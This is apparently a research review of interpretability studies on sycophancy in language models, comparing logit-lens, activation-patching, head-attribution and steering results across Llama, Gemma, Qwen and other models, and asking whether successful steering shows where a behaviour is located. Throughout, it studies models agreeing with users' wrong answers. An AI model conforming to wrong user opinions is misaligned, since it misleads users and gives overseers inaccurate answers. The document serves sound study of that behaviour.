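Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, define sycophancy as a model's tendency to conform to a user's stated opinion, even when the opinion is wrong. They measure it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. The plain version of each prompt contains the question and its four options. The opinion version adds a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always names a wrong option.

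Seven models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Agreement barely changed when the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. It was 13.6% higher on average when the user held the opinion ("I believe") than when a third person did ("They believe").

The two versions differ in little besides the opinion, so they suit activation patching. But the opinion makes one prompt longer, so positions don't line up one to one. The experiments below on user opinions and pressure from other models therefore compare the runs at the position where the model is about to write its answer.

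### Where a stated opinion changes the answer

Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only the logits of the four answer letters. They then rescaled these logits:

decision score of x = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

Suppose the logits of A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 4 and 1. B scores 1 because the lens ranks it first, and C scores (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. Logits of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would give the same scores, so the measure shows the options' order and relative spacing, but not whether the lens distinguishes them clearly.

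Up to about layer 10, the model favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's on either version of the prompt. The two answers' scores separated between layers 16 and 19, with the correct answer pulling ahead on plain prompts and the user's answer on opinion prompts. Wang and colleagues put the turning point at about layer 19. The correct answer never built up a strong lead on opinion prompts, so the opinion seems to have prevented that lead rather than reversed it.

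To choose a layer for patching, they used a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They computed it between the lens's predictions for the two versions of each prompt and defined the critical layer as the one where it was largest. This was layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen2.5 7B. The paper is inconsistent about Llama, however, and elsewhere puts the peak at around layer 23.

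The patching experiment used layers 32 and 27. Wang and colleagues copied the hidden state from the plain run into the opinion run, and Llama's sycophancy fell by 36%. Copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy.

The experiment cannot support this conclusion, because Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, and patching the last position at the final layer works for any behaviour. Locating the effect would have required patching earlier layers as well.

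### Pressure from several models

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) did patch earlier layers. They also studied Llama 3.1 8B, but with pressure from other AI models instead of a user's opinion. They used 400 MMLU humanities questions on which Llama gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8. The prompt contained short arguments for the same wrong option from three other models, followed by a statement that all three agreed.

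They count Llama as giving in when its hidden state at layer 25 is closer to the average state for the wrong letter than to the average for the correct one, regardless of its written answer. They report that by this measure, Llama gave in on 75.75% of the questions when the arguments appeared in the user's message, 97.75% when they appeared as Llama's own earlier replies, and 98% when they appeared as output from a tool.

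Kumarappan and Mujoo located the change with three methods:

- **Logit lens.** They looked for the first layer where the wrong letter led the correct one by a small margin for at least three layers in a row. This onset was at layer 17 when the arguments were in the user's message, and between layers 14 and 17 in all the conditions with strong pressure.
- **Frozen probe.** They trained a probe to read the correct letter from hidden states without pressure, then applied it unchanged to states with pressure. At the last layer, it was right 18.75% of the time for arguments in the user's message and 1.5% for arguments in Llama's own replies. Guessing would give 25%.
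- **Activation patching.** They copied the hidden state at the answer position from the run without pressure into the run with it. Pressure had lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.764. Patching at layers 10 to 12 recovered none of this, layer 14 recovered 0.289 and layer 16 recovered 0.668. From layer 18 onwards, patching recovered about 97% of the loss.

The lens and patching both point to roughly layers 14 to 18. The probe's accuracy at the last layer cannot confirm that location. It is below chance, which shows that pressure replaced the correct letter with another instead of just making it harder to decode, but we would expect such a score at the last layer of a model that answers most questions wrong.

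The patching curve is much better evidence than a patch at layer 32 alone, but it shows only at which layers the information reaches the last position, a handoff like the one Zahedi and colleagues measured. Two ordinary questions with different answers might produce a similar curve, so layers 14 to 18 may be where the model selects the answer letter whether or not sycophancy is involved.

Patching the attention and MLP outputs separately showed that the effect came from attention. At layer 17, replacing only the attention output recovered 0.547, while replacing only the MLP output changed the probability by −0.012. At layer 14, the figures were 0.230 and −0.017. This is partly due to the architecture, in which only attention can bring information from the arguments to the answer position. MLPs at earlier positions could still help process the arguments, but this experiment did not patch them.

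The same layers mattered in Mistral 7B, and in Llama on questions about science and computing. They also mattered when a single user insisted on a wrong answer to a calculation question, and patching worked best in that case at layer 18. The logit lens onset for a single user was layer 16 on calculation questions but layer 27 on humanities questions. A late logit lens reading, like the one Wang and colleagues found, is therefore compatible with an earlier site for patching.

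Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried to undo the pressure with a steering direction. At layer 25, they subtracted a multiple of the difference between the mean states with and without pressure. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 32.5 percentage points, but only 10.5 of those points went to the correct answer, and the rest went to the other two wrong options.

Patching at the same layer had recovered nearly everything. The gap probably arises because a patch restores the correct letter for each question, while a vector averaged over questions with different correct letters cannot favour the right one each time. A site where patching works well may therefore be a poor place to add a fixed vector when the required change differs from prompt to prompt.

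### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared prompts in which the user's stated opinion is wrong with prompts in which it is right. A typical prompt gives a trivia question and says, "I believe the answer is X. Am I correct?" A second task asks whether statements are true or false, without giving a user's opinion. Pandey calls this task factual lying, although it contrasts false statements with true ones and does not require the model to lie.

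For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output differed between the wrong and right versions:

importance = ‖W_O(v_wrong − v_right)‖

Here v is the head's average activation at the last token, and W_O is the matrix that maps it to the residual stream. Pandey describes this score as a form of direct logit attribution, but it leaves out the projection onto the unembedding, so it doesn't measure which answer the head's output makes more likely. Suppose w_A − w_B = (1, −1), and the output differences for three heads are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). The heads contribute 3, −3 and 0 to the logit difference, but their importance scores are 3, 3 and 4.2.

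In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the 15 most important heads for sycophancy were also among the 15 most important for judging statements. About one would overlap by chance. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%.

Pandey checked the heads' importance scores by patching heads one at a time in three models. The scores correlated with the patching effects at 0.41 to 0.61. Direct logit attribution had near-zero correlations in SmolLM3 and OLMo3, perhaps because, unlike it, both of Pandey's measures compare the same two prompts. When Pandey ranked the heads by patching instead, sycophancy and statement judging shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, path patching over 275 connections had nearly identical effects on the two tasks (correlation 0.993).

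Finding the important heads did not show whether disabling them would raise or lower sycophancy. Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements hardly changed, so in that model the heads reduce agreement with users who are wrong. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages had no clear effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy among the heads.

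### Comparing the direction with the unembedding

The sign matters for Pandey's sycophancy direction too. It is the average hidden state when the user is wrong minus the average when the user is right, so it represents the user's error rather than the model's agreement. Removing it raised the sycophancy rate from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma 2 27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B. A researcher who subtracted this direction to reduce sycophancy would probably increase it.

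Applying the unembedding to the direction would have helped avoid this mistake. In Gemma, the positive end favoured words such as "neither", "none", "nothing" and "meaningless", and the negative end "yup", "agreed" and "yes". In Qwen, the positive end favoured "never" and a Chinese expression for "don't recognize", and the negative end "yes" and a Chinese word for "indeed". The direction therefore points from accepting a claim to rejecting it.

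The prompts ask "Am I correct?", so these words are close to the answers the model can give, which may be why the lists are readable. The lists do not show that the direction works only by promoting such words. A single direction also does not cover every kind of agreement. When Pandey used opinions without a correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads were important, but the resulting direction was almost perpendicular to the one for factual correctness.

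The most important heads in Gemma 2 2B attended to much the same tokens whether the user was right or wrong. The information about the error must already have been at those tokens, so earlier layers at those positions are another possible place to steer. In Qwen2.5 72B, some late MLPs also had large effects. Removing the MLP at layer 78 changed the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing by 4.70 but barely changed the shared heads' output. The finding that MLPs play almost no part at the answer position in Llama 3.1 8B may therefore not hold for other models and prompts.

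Pandey also used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers, comparing cases where the model resisted the user with cases where it gave in. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap in log-odds peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26, then fell to 8.9. In Mistral 7B, it peaked at layer 30 of 32. Pandey interprets the fall as late layers overriding a correct answer. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest at the last layer, so the lens showed no such override. Even in the smaller models, late layers may shrink the gap without causing the sycophancy.

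### A sycophancy direction before and after fine-tuning

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. Pre-training on large amounts of text produces a base model, supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example replies, and preference training uses pairs of replies in which one is preferred to the other. Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training, because people often prefer replies that agree with them.

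In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in three model families (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B) whose developers released a version after each training stage. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the version after supervised fine-tuning scored at least 92% as high as the version after preference training. Kumarappan and Mujoo likewise found that base models gave in to pressure at least as often as their tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

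Yang and colleagues used the multiple-choice method behind Contrastive Activation Addition to build a sycophancy direction for the base and final versions. They used 450 questions, each with a user's biography and views. Unlike Pandey's direction, this one points towards agreement.

To choose a layer, they added the direction at every token position and tried every layer, using six strengths between −3 and 3 standard deviations of the activations along the direction. For each layer, they took the largest increase in the log-odds of the agreeing answer under positive steering and the largest decrease under negative steering. They excluded strengths that cut the total probability of the two letters by more than half. They chose the layer with the largest sum of increase and decrease.

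Fine-tuning changed the best layer only in SmolLM3, where the rule selected layer 18 for the base version and layer 15 for the final version. It selected layer 13 for both versions of OLMo 3 and layer 12 for both versions of Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues then steered the final versions on 20 open-ended prompts, such as a request to praise a poor wedding toast, and had a judge grade sycophancy from 0 to 100.

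| Final version | Layer | Largest increase in log-odds | Largest decrease in log-odds | Judged sycophancy at −3 / 0 / +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 15 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 16.8 / 23.0 / 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13 | −0.10 | 0.76 | 16.2 / 27.2 / 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 12 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 16.2 / 21.5 / 41.8 |

On the multiple-choice questions, steering SmolLM3 could lower the probability of the agreeing answer from 83% to about 56%, but could raise it only to about 84%. On open-ended prompts, by contrast, the increase was much larger than the decrease. The replies stayed coherent, so damaged text does not explain the increase.

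Yang and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to the word "Agree". Strong positive steering made the models choose "Agree" even when the user's stated views called for "Disagree", so the layer rule measured a general tendency to choose "Agree" as well as sycophancy. A rule that required good results in both directions chose layers 16, 26 and 28, but the late layers it chose for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 worked poorly on open-ended prompts, where layer 15 was best in all three models.

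As a control, they drew three random directions for each model, scaled them to the length of the strongest sycophancy push, and added them at layer 15. None changed the judged score or the log-odds by more than noise, whereas the sycophancy direction at that layer raised the judged score by 26 to 27 points in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3. But the control does not rule out that the sycophancy direction pushes the models towards "Agree" in general, because a random direction would be unlikely to do that.

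Yang and colleagues also used the direction to search the training data for sycophancy. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. But for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top dataset consisted of maths problems about characters such as a farmer named Mr. Johnson. High-scoring texts often contained named people and cheerful words. So the direction can steer replies towards sycophancy but also gives high scores to text that isn't sycophantic, which weakens the conclusions about where in the training data the behaviour came from.

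Later training can change the behaviour without removing the components involved. Pandey compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base model but newer fine-tuning. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but sycophancy and statement judging still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, compared with 57 in Llama 3.1. Removing the direction raised sycophancy by 27 points in Llama 3.3, compared with 10.5 in Llama 3.1.

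### Patching between a base model and its tuned version

Patching can also compare two models instead of two prompts. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, copied hidden states from the tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B into its base version, one layer at a time. Both versions have 16 layers and process the same text, so their positions match. The layers after the patched one still have the base model's weights, so patching a whole layer does not guarantee full recovery here, and the results can differ between layers.

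Chaudhury used 80 pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The outcome was the log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one:

preference = log P(preferred reply) − log P(rejected reply)

Patching activations from the tuned model into the base model raised this preference most in the middle layers. Patching in random activations or the base model's own activations had almost no effect. The tuned model's middle-layer states were therefore sufficient to produce the preference in the base model, but replacing them with the base model's states barely changed the preference in the tuned model.

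Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each layer. Only layer 8, counting from 0, had a nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as further evidence that the preference is concentrated there. But the coefficient was −0.18, so a larger difference between the models at layer 8 predicted a smaller gain from patching. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several correlated predictors, so neighbouring layers could matter even though their coefficients were zero.

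At layer 9, Chaudhury reduced the tuned activations to their four strongest directions before patching. Patching with these had an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. A steering method might therefore need only a few directions, although Chaudhury did not test adding a fixed vector.

The size of these effects calls for caution. A change of 160 in log-probability multiplies the odds between two replies by e¹⁶⁰, far more than one would expect from a modest change in preference. Patching activations from the preferred reply raised the preference and patching those from the rejected reply lowered it, so the patches may have carried information about the text of the reply as well as the effect of tuning. The paper also describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned in one place and preference-trained in another, so the result cannot be attributed to preference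 training alone.

### What each method located

Llama 3.1 8B allows the closest comparison, because Tülu 3 8B shares its base model. Patching under pressure from other models points to layers 14 to 18, and the lens points to layers 14 to 19 in most conditions. Steering Tülu 3 worked best at layer 12 on multiple-choice questions and at layer 15 on open-ended prompts. Bajwa and Poesio's experiments on Llama 3.1 8B pointed to layers 6 to 10, but those experiments measured whether the model recognised sycophancy in a transcript.

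Steering can work at layer 12, where patching did nothing, because the patches changed only the answer position, while Yang and colleagues added their vector at every position, including those that later attention heads read from. Tracing only the last position may therefore place the best layer for steering later than it really is.

| Study | Logit lens or unembedding | Patching | Component scores | Steering |
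|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | User's answer overtakes at about layer 19 | Changes answers at layer 32, the last layer | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo, Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong letter leads from layers 14–17 under strong pressure | Recovery rises over layers 14–18, through attention | Not tested | Layer 25 lowers the wrong answer but barely restores the correct one |
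| Pandey, Gemma 2 2B unless stated | Gap peaks at layer 19 of 26; direction runs from "yes" to "none" | 10 of the top 15 heads shared with statement judging | 13 of the top 15 heads shared | Removing the direction raises sycophancy (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Yang and colleagues, three families | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Layers 15, 13 and 12 on multiple choice; layer 15 on open-ended prompts |
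| Chaudhury, Llama 3.2 1B | Not tested | Middle layers, especially 8 and 9 of 16 | Not tested | Not tested |

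## Whether successful steering shows where a behaviour is located

Steering at a layer or head can change a behaviour that isn't located there, and it can fail where tracing or attribution does locate the behaviour. There are clear examples of both, so neither result can be reliably inferred from the other.

Saying that a behaviour is "located" at a site can mean several things. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, point out that in the weakest sense it means only that a change at the site can change the behaviour, which any successful steering experiment shows by definition. In the strongest sense, it means that the site is the only one that matters, or at least a necessary one. Someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads needs the strong sense, because otherwise other heads could change the behaviour unnoticed.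 Steering requires only the weak sense, plus a reason to expect this site to work better than others.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

The first strong challenge came from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which studied edits to a model's weights. Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose a layer for ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. For instance, ROME can make a model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its tracing effect is largest.

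Hase and colleagues took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They traced each fact and edited it at nine layers, one at a time. They measured success with the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.91 gives 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9.

In a regression analysis, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, the tracing effect at that layer explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

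These figures left little variance for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so most of the variance was probably between the last layer and the rest. Their wider experiments are a better test because they combined five editing goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, with four editing methods. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2%.

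Tracing helped Hase and colleagues choose which layer to edit most when they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the right answer despite it, a task that closely resembles tracing. Even then, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override information from others.

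### What carries over to steering

ROME adds the product of two vectors, u and k, to a weight matrix W. For an input x, the MLP's output becomes

(W + ukᵀ)x = Wx + (k · x)u

The edit therefore adds u to the output, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. This is much like steering with a vector that ROME has fitted to one fact and that acts mainly when the fact's subject appears. A well-fitted steering vector can probably also override information from elsewhere, so its success doesn't show that the model stored the information where the vector was added.

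The 3.2% figure does not apply directly to steering. A difference of means averages over many prompts, so it may be less able to override other layers than an edit fitted to one fact. The regressions also mainly tested whether tracing predicts which facts are easy to edit at a given layer, while someone who steers usually wants the layer that works best on average. The tracing used noise, probabilities and windows of five layers, and Zhang and Nanda later advised against all three. However, the result held with other window sizes and with a method that sets activations to zero.

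### Random heads that steer as well as selected ones

Wang and Veitch directly tested whether successful steering shows where a behaviour is located. They repeated Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention (ITI) on Alpaca 7B, using the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. For comparison, they drew 16 heads at random, steered them in the same way, and repeated this 16 times. Steering the selected heads gave a much higher combined score for truthful and informative answers (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

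This looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special. But ITI may not be the best way to steer a given set of heads, so Wang and Veitch next trained an intervention for each set. At each layer, ITI adds α Σ W_h θ_h to the residual stream r, where the sum runs over the chosen heads, θ_h is the steering vector for head h, and W_h is that head's output matrix. The trained version is

r ← r + (g · o) Σ W_h b_h

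Here b_h replaces θ_h, and o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer. The product g · o replaces the fixed strength α, so the strength can vary with the input.

To choose g and b_h, they used pairs of true and false answers to the same question and minimised

(change in log[P(true) / P(false)] − 1/(2τ))²

With τ = 0.5, the target is a change of 1, which multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 2.7. Because the target is finite, training doesn't reward pushing the model past it.

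Training this intervention on all heads gave answers that were almost always both truthful and informative. Training it on the 16 selected heads worked about as well. But training it on 16 random heads often worked just as well, even though the same random sets had done badly with ITI.

Sixteen heads may be enough to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch trained interventions on 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these interventions matched the result of training all the heads, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

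These interventions are less local than they seem, because training restricted b_h to the chosen heads but not g. Even when the vector enters through a single head, its strength can depend on all 32 heads in that layer. The study also covers only one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model. But the selected and random heads had the same advantages, so neither limitation explains why the selected heads did no better than the random ones.

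The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probability the model assigns to prewritten answers. These heads may therefore matter more for scoring a given answer than for generating one.

### Why a weak intervention can make a site look special

ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors. At a head where true and false answers produce similar activations, the probe is inaccurate and the difference of means is mostly noise. Steering with that difference fails, but a better vector might work at the same head.

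Suppose the best vector at each of two heads raises truthfulness by 10 points, and other vectors of the same length have an effect proportional to their cosine with the best one. If the difference of means has a cosine of 0.8 with the best vector at the first head and 0.1 at the second, steering with it raises truthfulness by 8 points at the first head and 1 point at the second. The first head looks eight times as important, although the two are equally good places to steer, because the comparison measures how well the difference of means finds a good vector at each head.

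This is still useful to someone who plans to steer with a difference of means, because Wang and Veitch's first experiment shows that the selected heads are better places to use that method.

A trained intervention can mislead in the opposite way. It may produce a behaviour in a way the model never does on its own, like the learned directions that Makelov and colleagues studied. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical framework for interpretability, explains that steering along such a dormant direction can show how to control the model without showing how it reasons. So successful steering with random heads does not show that the model represents truthfulness in all of them.

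### Three heads that control persona

A later paper, *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), makes a much stronger claim for localisation. It reports that three attention heads control a model's persona, all in layer 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and all in layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. The study tested six traits, including sycophancy, humour and a tendency to hallucinate.

They first computed a difference of means for each trait at every layer and sublayer. Its direction in the residual stream changed abruptly after one attention sublayer and then stayed nearly constant. To rank the heads in that sublayer, they used

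score of head i = d_i · d

where d_i is the head's own difference of means, mapped to the residual stream, and d is the difference for the whole sublayer. Since d is the sum of all the d_i, the scores add up to the squared length of d. For example, if three heads have differences (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1), then d = (4, 0) and the scores are 12, 4 and 0. The same three heads ranked highest for every trait.

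A judge model graded each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Izawa and colleagues calculated the highest average trait score that steering at each site could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, compared with 28.9 for the whole attention output and 17.8 for the residual stream after the MLP. They ran 12 comparisons per model, six for adding a trait and six for suppressing one. The three heads did best in 11 of the 12 in Qwen and 9 in Llama.

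These comparisons show that steering a few heads can work better than steering a whole layer. They don't answer Wang and Veitch's objection, because Izawa and colleagues did not steer three random heads from across the model or train an intervention at other heads. When they steered heads one at a time, heads with higher scores tended to have larger effects. But Izawa and colleagues used the same multiplier for every head, and a head with a longer d_i tends to get both a higher score and a larger push.

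They also tested whether the heads are necessary by setting high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero. This sharply reduced the traits that a prompt had asked for, while zeroing random heads did not. This result is better evidence of location than successful steering, because it shows the model normally uses the heads. But they removed heads from three layers in turn, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the three heads they steered.

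The method has had mixed results elsewhere. *LocUS* tested it at its published strengths on three models. The method cut toxicity by 93% in a DeepSeek model, 68% in Mistral and 12% in Llama, but changed judged sycophancy by no more than 6% in any of them. Other strengths might have worked better. The paper's own way of choosing heads usually beat steering every layer when both used the same total steering strength. The paper did not report a comparison with random heads either.

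### Comparing selected heads with random ones

Several other studies did steer random sites. When Stöhr and colleagues steered the same number of random heads as in their main experiment on images, accuracy did not improve in the same way, and the results varied widely between runs. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, steering heads chosen by direct logit attribution worked much better than steering a random half of all heads, and steering the random half also made the output collapse about 17 times as often. Steering only the heads that attribution had not chosen was worse still. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which steers individual activation values in Gemma 2 9B, steering selected values gave an average accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 79.1% for random ones.

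So selecting sites can help when the number of sites is fixed. But Wang and Veitch also found this advantage with ITI, and it disappeared when they used trained interventions, so these results don't show that the random sites couldn't produce the behaviour. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues come closest to testing this. The heads they chose by patching had a smaller advantage over random ones with a trained edit than with a difference of means. However, the trained edit did worse overall, so it was not the best possible intervention.

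*ChainSearch* (2026) chose heads by how well their activations separated two groups of examples and found no consistent advantage over randomly chosen heads. Reversing the steering direction didn't consistently reverse the effect, so the directions may have been too poor to reveal a difference between heads.

The number of random sets also matters. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to relevant parts of an image. They took the top 100 heads under each of 12 versions of a common selection score. They steered the model by forcing these heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four. They then compared the probability of the correct answer when the heads attended to the correct picture and when they attended to a wrong one.

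None of the 12 selected sets steered significantly better than random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The random sets' scores ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, while the selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Comparing the same selected heads with a single random set could therefore have made them look very good or very bad.

Blocking the heads from attending to the image gave a much clearer result. For two of the selected sets, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more on images that showed the answer than on unrelated ones, while for random sets the difference was close to zero. These two sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. Heads can therefore be necessary for a task without being an unusually good place to steer it. However, Kadir and Sonntag overrode attention very strongly instead of adding a vector,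 so a gentler intervention might have separated the sets.

### A located decision that steering barely changes

Knowing where a behaviour is located also doesn't guarantee that steering there will work. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls the kind of mismatch seen with probes a "predict/control discrepancy".

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, looked for this discrepancy in sign errors. For example, Qwen2.5 72B answered a determinant problem with 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one minus where a plus belonged. They collected such errors from five models on determinants and integration by parts. They then ran each model on its own solution again and applied the logit lens just before the wrong sign. They counted an error as late if the wrong sign's lead over the correct one peaked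 in the last quarter of the layers.

They used direct logit attribution to find the MLPs that contributed most to this lead, then subtracted a direction for "minus" at those layers. The table shows how often subtracting it at the highest of three strengths changed a wrongly written minus.

| Model | Late errors, determinants | Signs changed, determinants | Signs changed, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
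| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

Random directions of the same size changed 1 sign in 923. Phi-4 had the largest share of late errors but hardly responded to steering, as Agarwal and colleagues had predicted before they scored the final set of problems. The mismatch depends mainly on Phi-4, because the other four models responded to a similar degree on determinants.

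About 15 of Phi-4's MLPs contributed to the sign, compared with a handful in the other models. Phi-4 is therefore the least localised of the five by number of contributing components, which makes its resistance to steering less surprising. The paper calls it the best-localised model because it measures localisation by when the sign becomes readable.

The logit gap between the two signs was also much larger in Phi-4. On determinants, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits, and removing the contributions of the top 15 MLPs reduced this lead by only 1.34. A push that changes the sign in another model may therefore move Phi-4's logits without changing its answer. Even when Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each problem, they changed only about half of Phi-4's errors.

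They suggest that steering works on layers that always favour minus and fails on layers that reinforce whichever sign the model has already chosen. Their results don't fit this well, because Llama's main layer reinforces the chosen sign, yet Llama responded to steering most strongly on integration.

In Llama, steering also located a direction that controls whether the model writes a minus sign, rather than whether the sign is correct. Steering along it removed 131 of 138 correct minus signs from determinants and none of 72 correct plus signs.

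### Different vectors, the same later components

Vectors added at different sites may produce a behaviour through the same later components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026) gives partial evidence for this in a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B.

The researchers compared runs on the same text with and without the steering vector. They used a form of attribution patching to score each connection between components after the steered layer. To reduce errors from curvature, they averaged the gradient over ten steps from no steering to full steering. They then kept the highest-scoring connections and set the rest to their unsteered values. In each model, keeping 8% to 11% of the connections preserved 85% of the vector's effect on the logits.

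In Gemma and Llama, they repeated this with two trained vectors at the same layer as the difference-of-means vector. The three vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90% of their connections. Each vector kept most of its effect when limited to another vector's circuit, but less than 10% when limited to random circuits twice as large.

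Random circuits are a weak control, because most of their connections probably matter little for any output. A stricter control would use a vector for an unrelated behaviour. If that vector relied on the same connections, the shared circuit would show how vectors at that layer generally reach the output, not where the model handles refusal. The study tested only one behaviour and steered only one layer per model, so it does not show whether vectors added at different layers or heads also share a circuit.

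The researchers also tested how the vector acts on attention. At each generated token, they recorded the attention weights without steering and used them in the steered run. This reduced steering performance by 8.83% on average, and by between 3% and 15% in individual tests. Holding fixed the information that heads copy from each position reduced it by 64%. Refusal vectors therefore seem to work mostly by changing what heads copy rather than where they attend. Sinii and colleagues found something similar for their reasoning vector in Qwen's last layer.

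### Whether located sites transfer to other models

A site that works well in one model may not work well in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two steering methods based on activation patching on up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Both methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. The tasks included naming a country's capital, giving an antonym and translating a word.

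The first method builds a "function vector". It ranks attention heads by how much patching in their average output helps the model answer. It then sums the average outputs of the top heads and adds the result to the residual stream at one layer. The second method uses a "task vector", the whole hidden state from a prompt with examples.

For each model and task, Da Silva and colleagues compared accuracy under steering with accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows for how many model-task combinations steering reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

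| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the same test words to choose the best settings and to score them. Using the layer that worked best in another model would probably do worse, since the best layer varied widely between models and tasks.

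The number of heads needed also differed between models. In GPT-J, the model used in the original work on function vectors, about ten heads were enough. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities did not work until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Translation into English usually needed few heads, while translation from English often needed 64 or more. Izawa and colleagues also found that in two larger models, the heads for persona were spread over several layers instead of one.

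Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which is based on the logit lens and adds no steering vector. It favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges in late layers. On one TruthfulQA score, it raised Llama 1 7B from 0.41 to 0.52 and Pythia 6.9B from 0.37 to 0.52. It made almost no difference in six other models and lowered Qwen2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. In the models the researchers examined, the probabilities of true and false answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to separate them.

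They looked for an explanation in the models' size, number of heads, vocabulary and other design features, but found no clear pattern. A researcher therefore can't tell from a model's specifications whether a layer or set of heads found in another model will work in it, and has to test it again.
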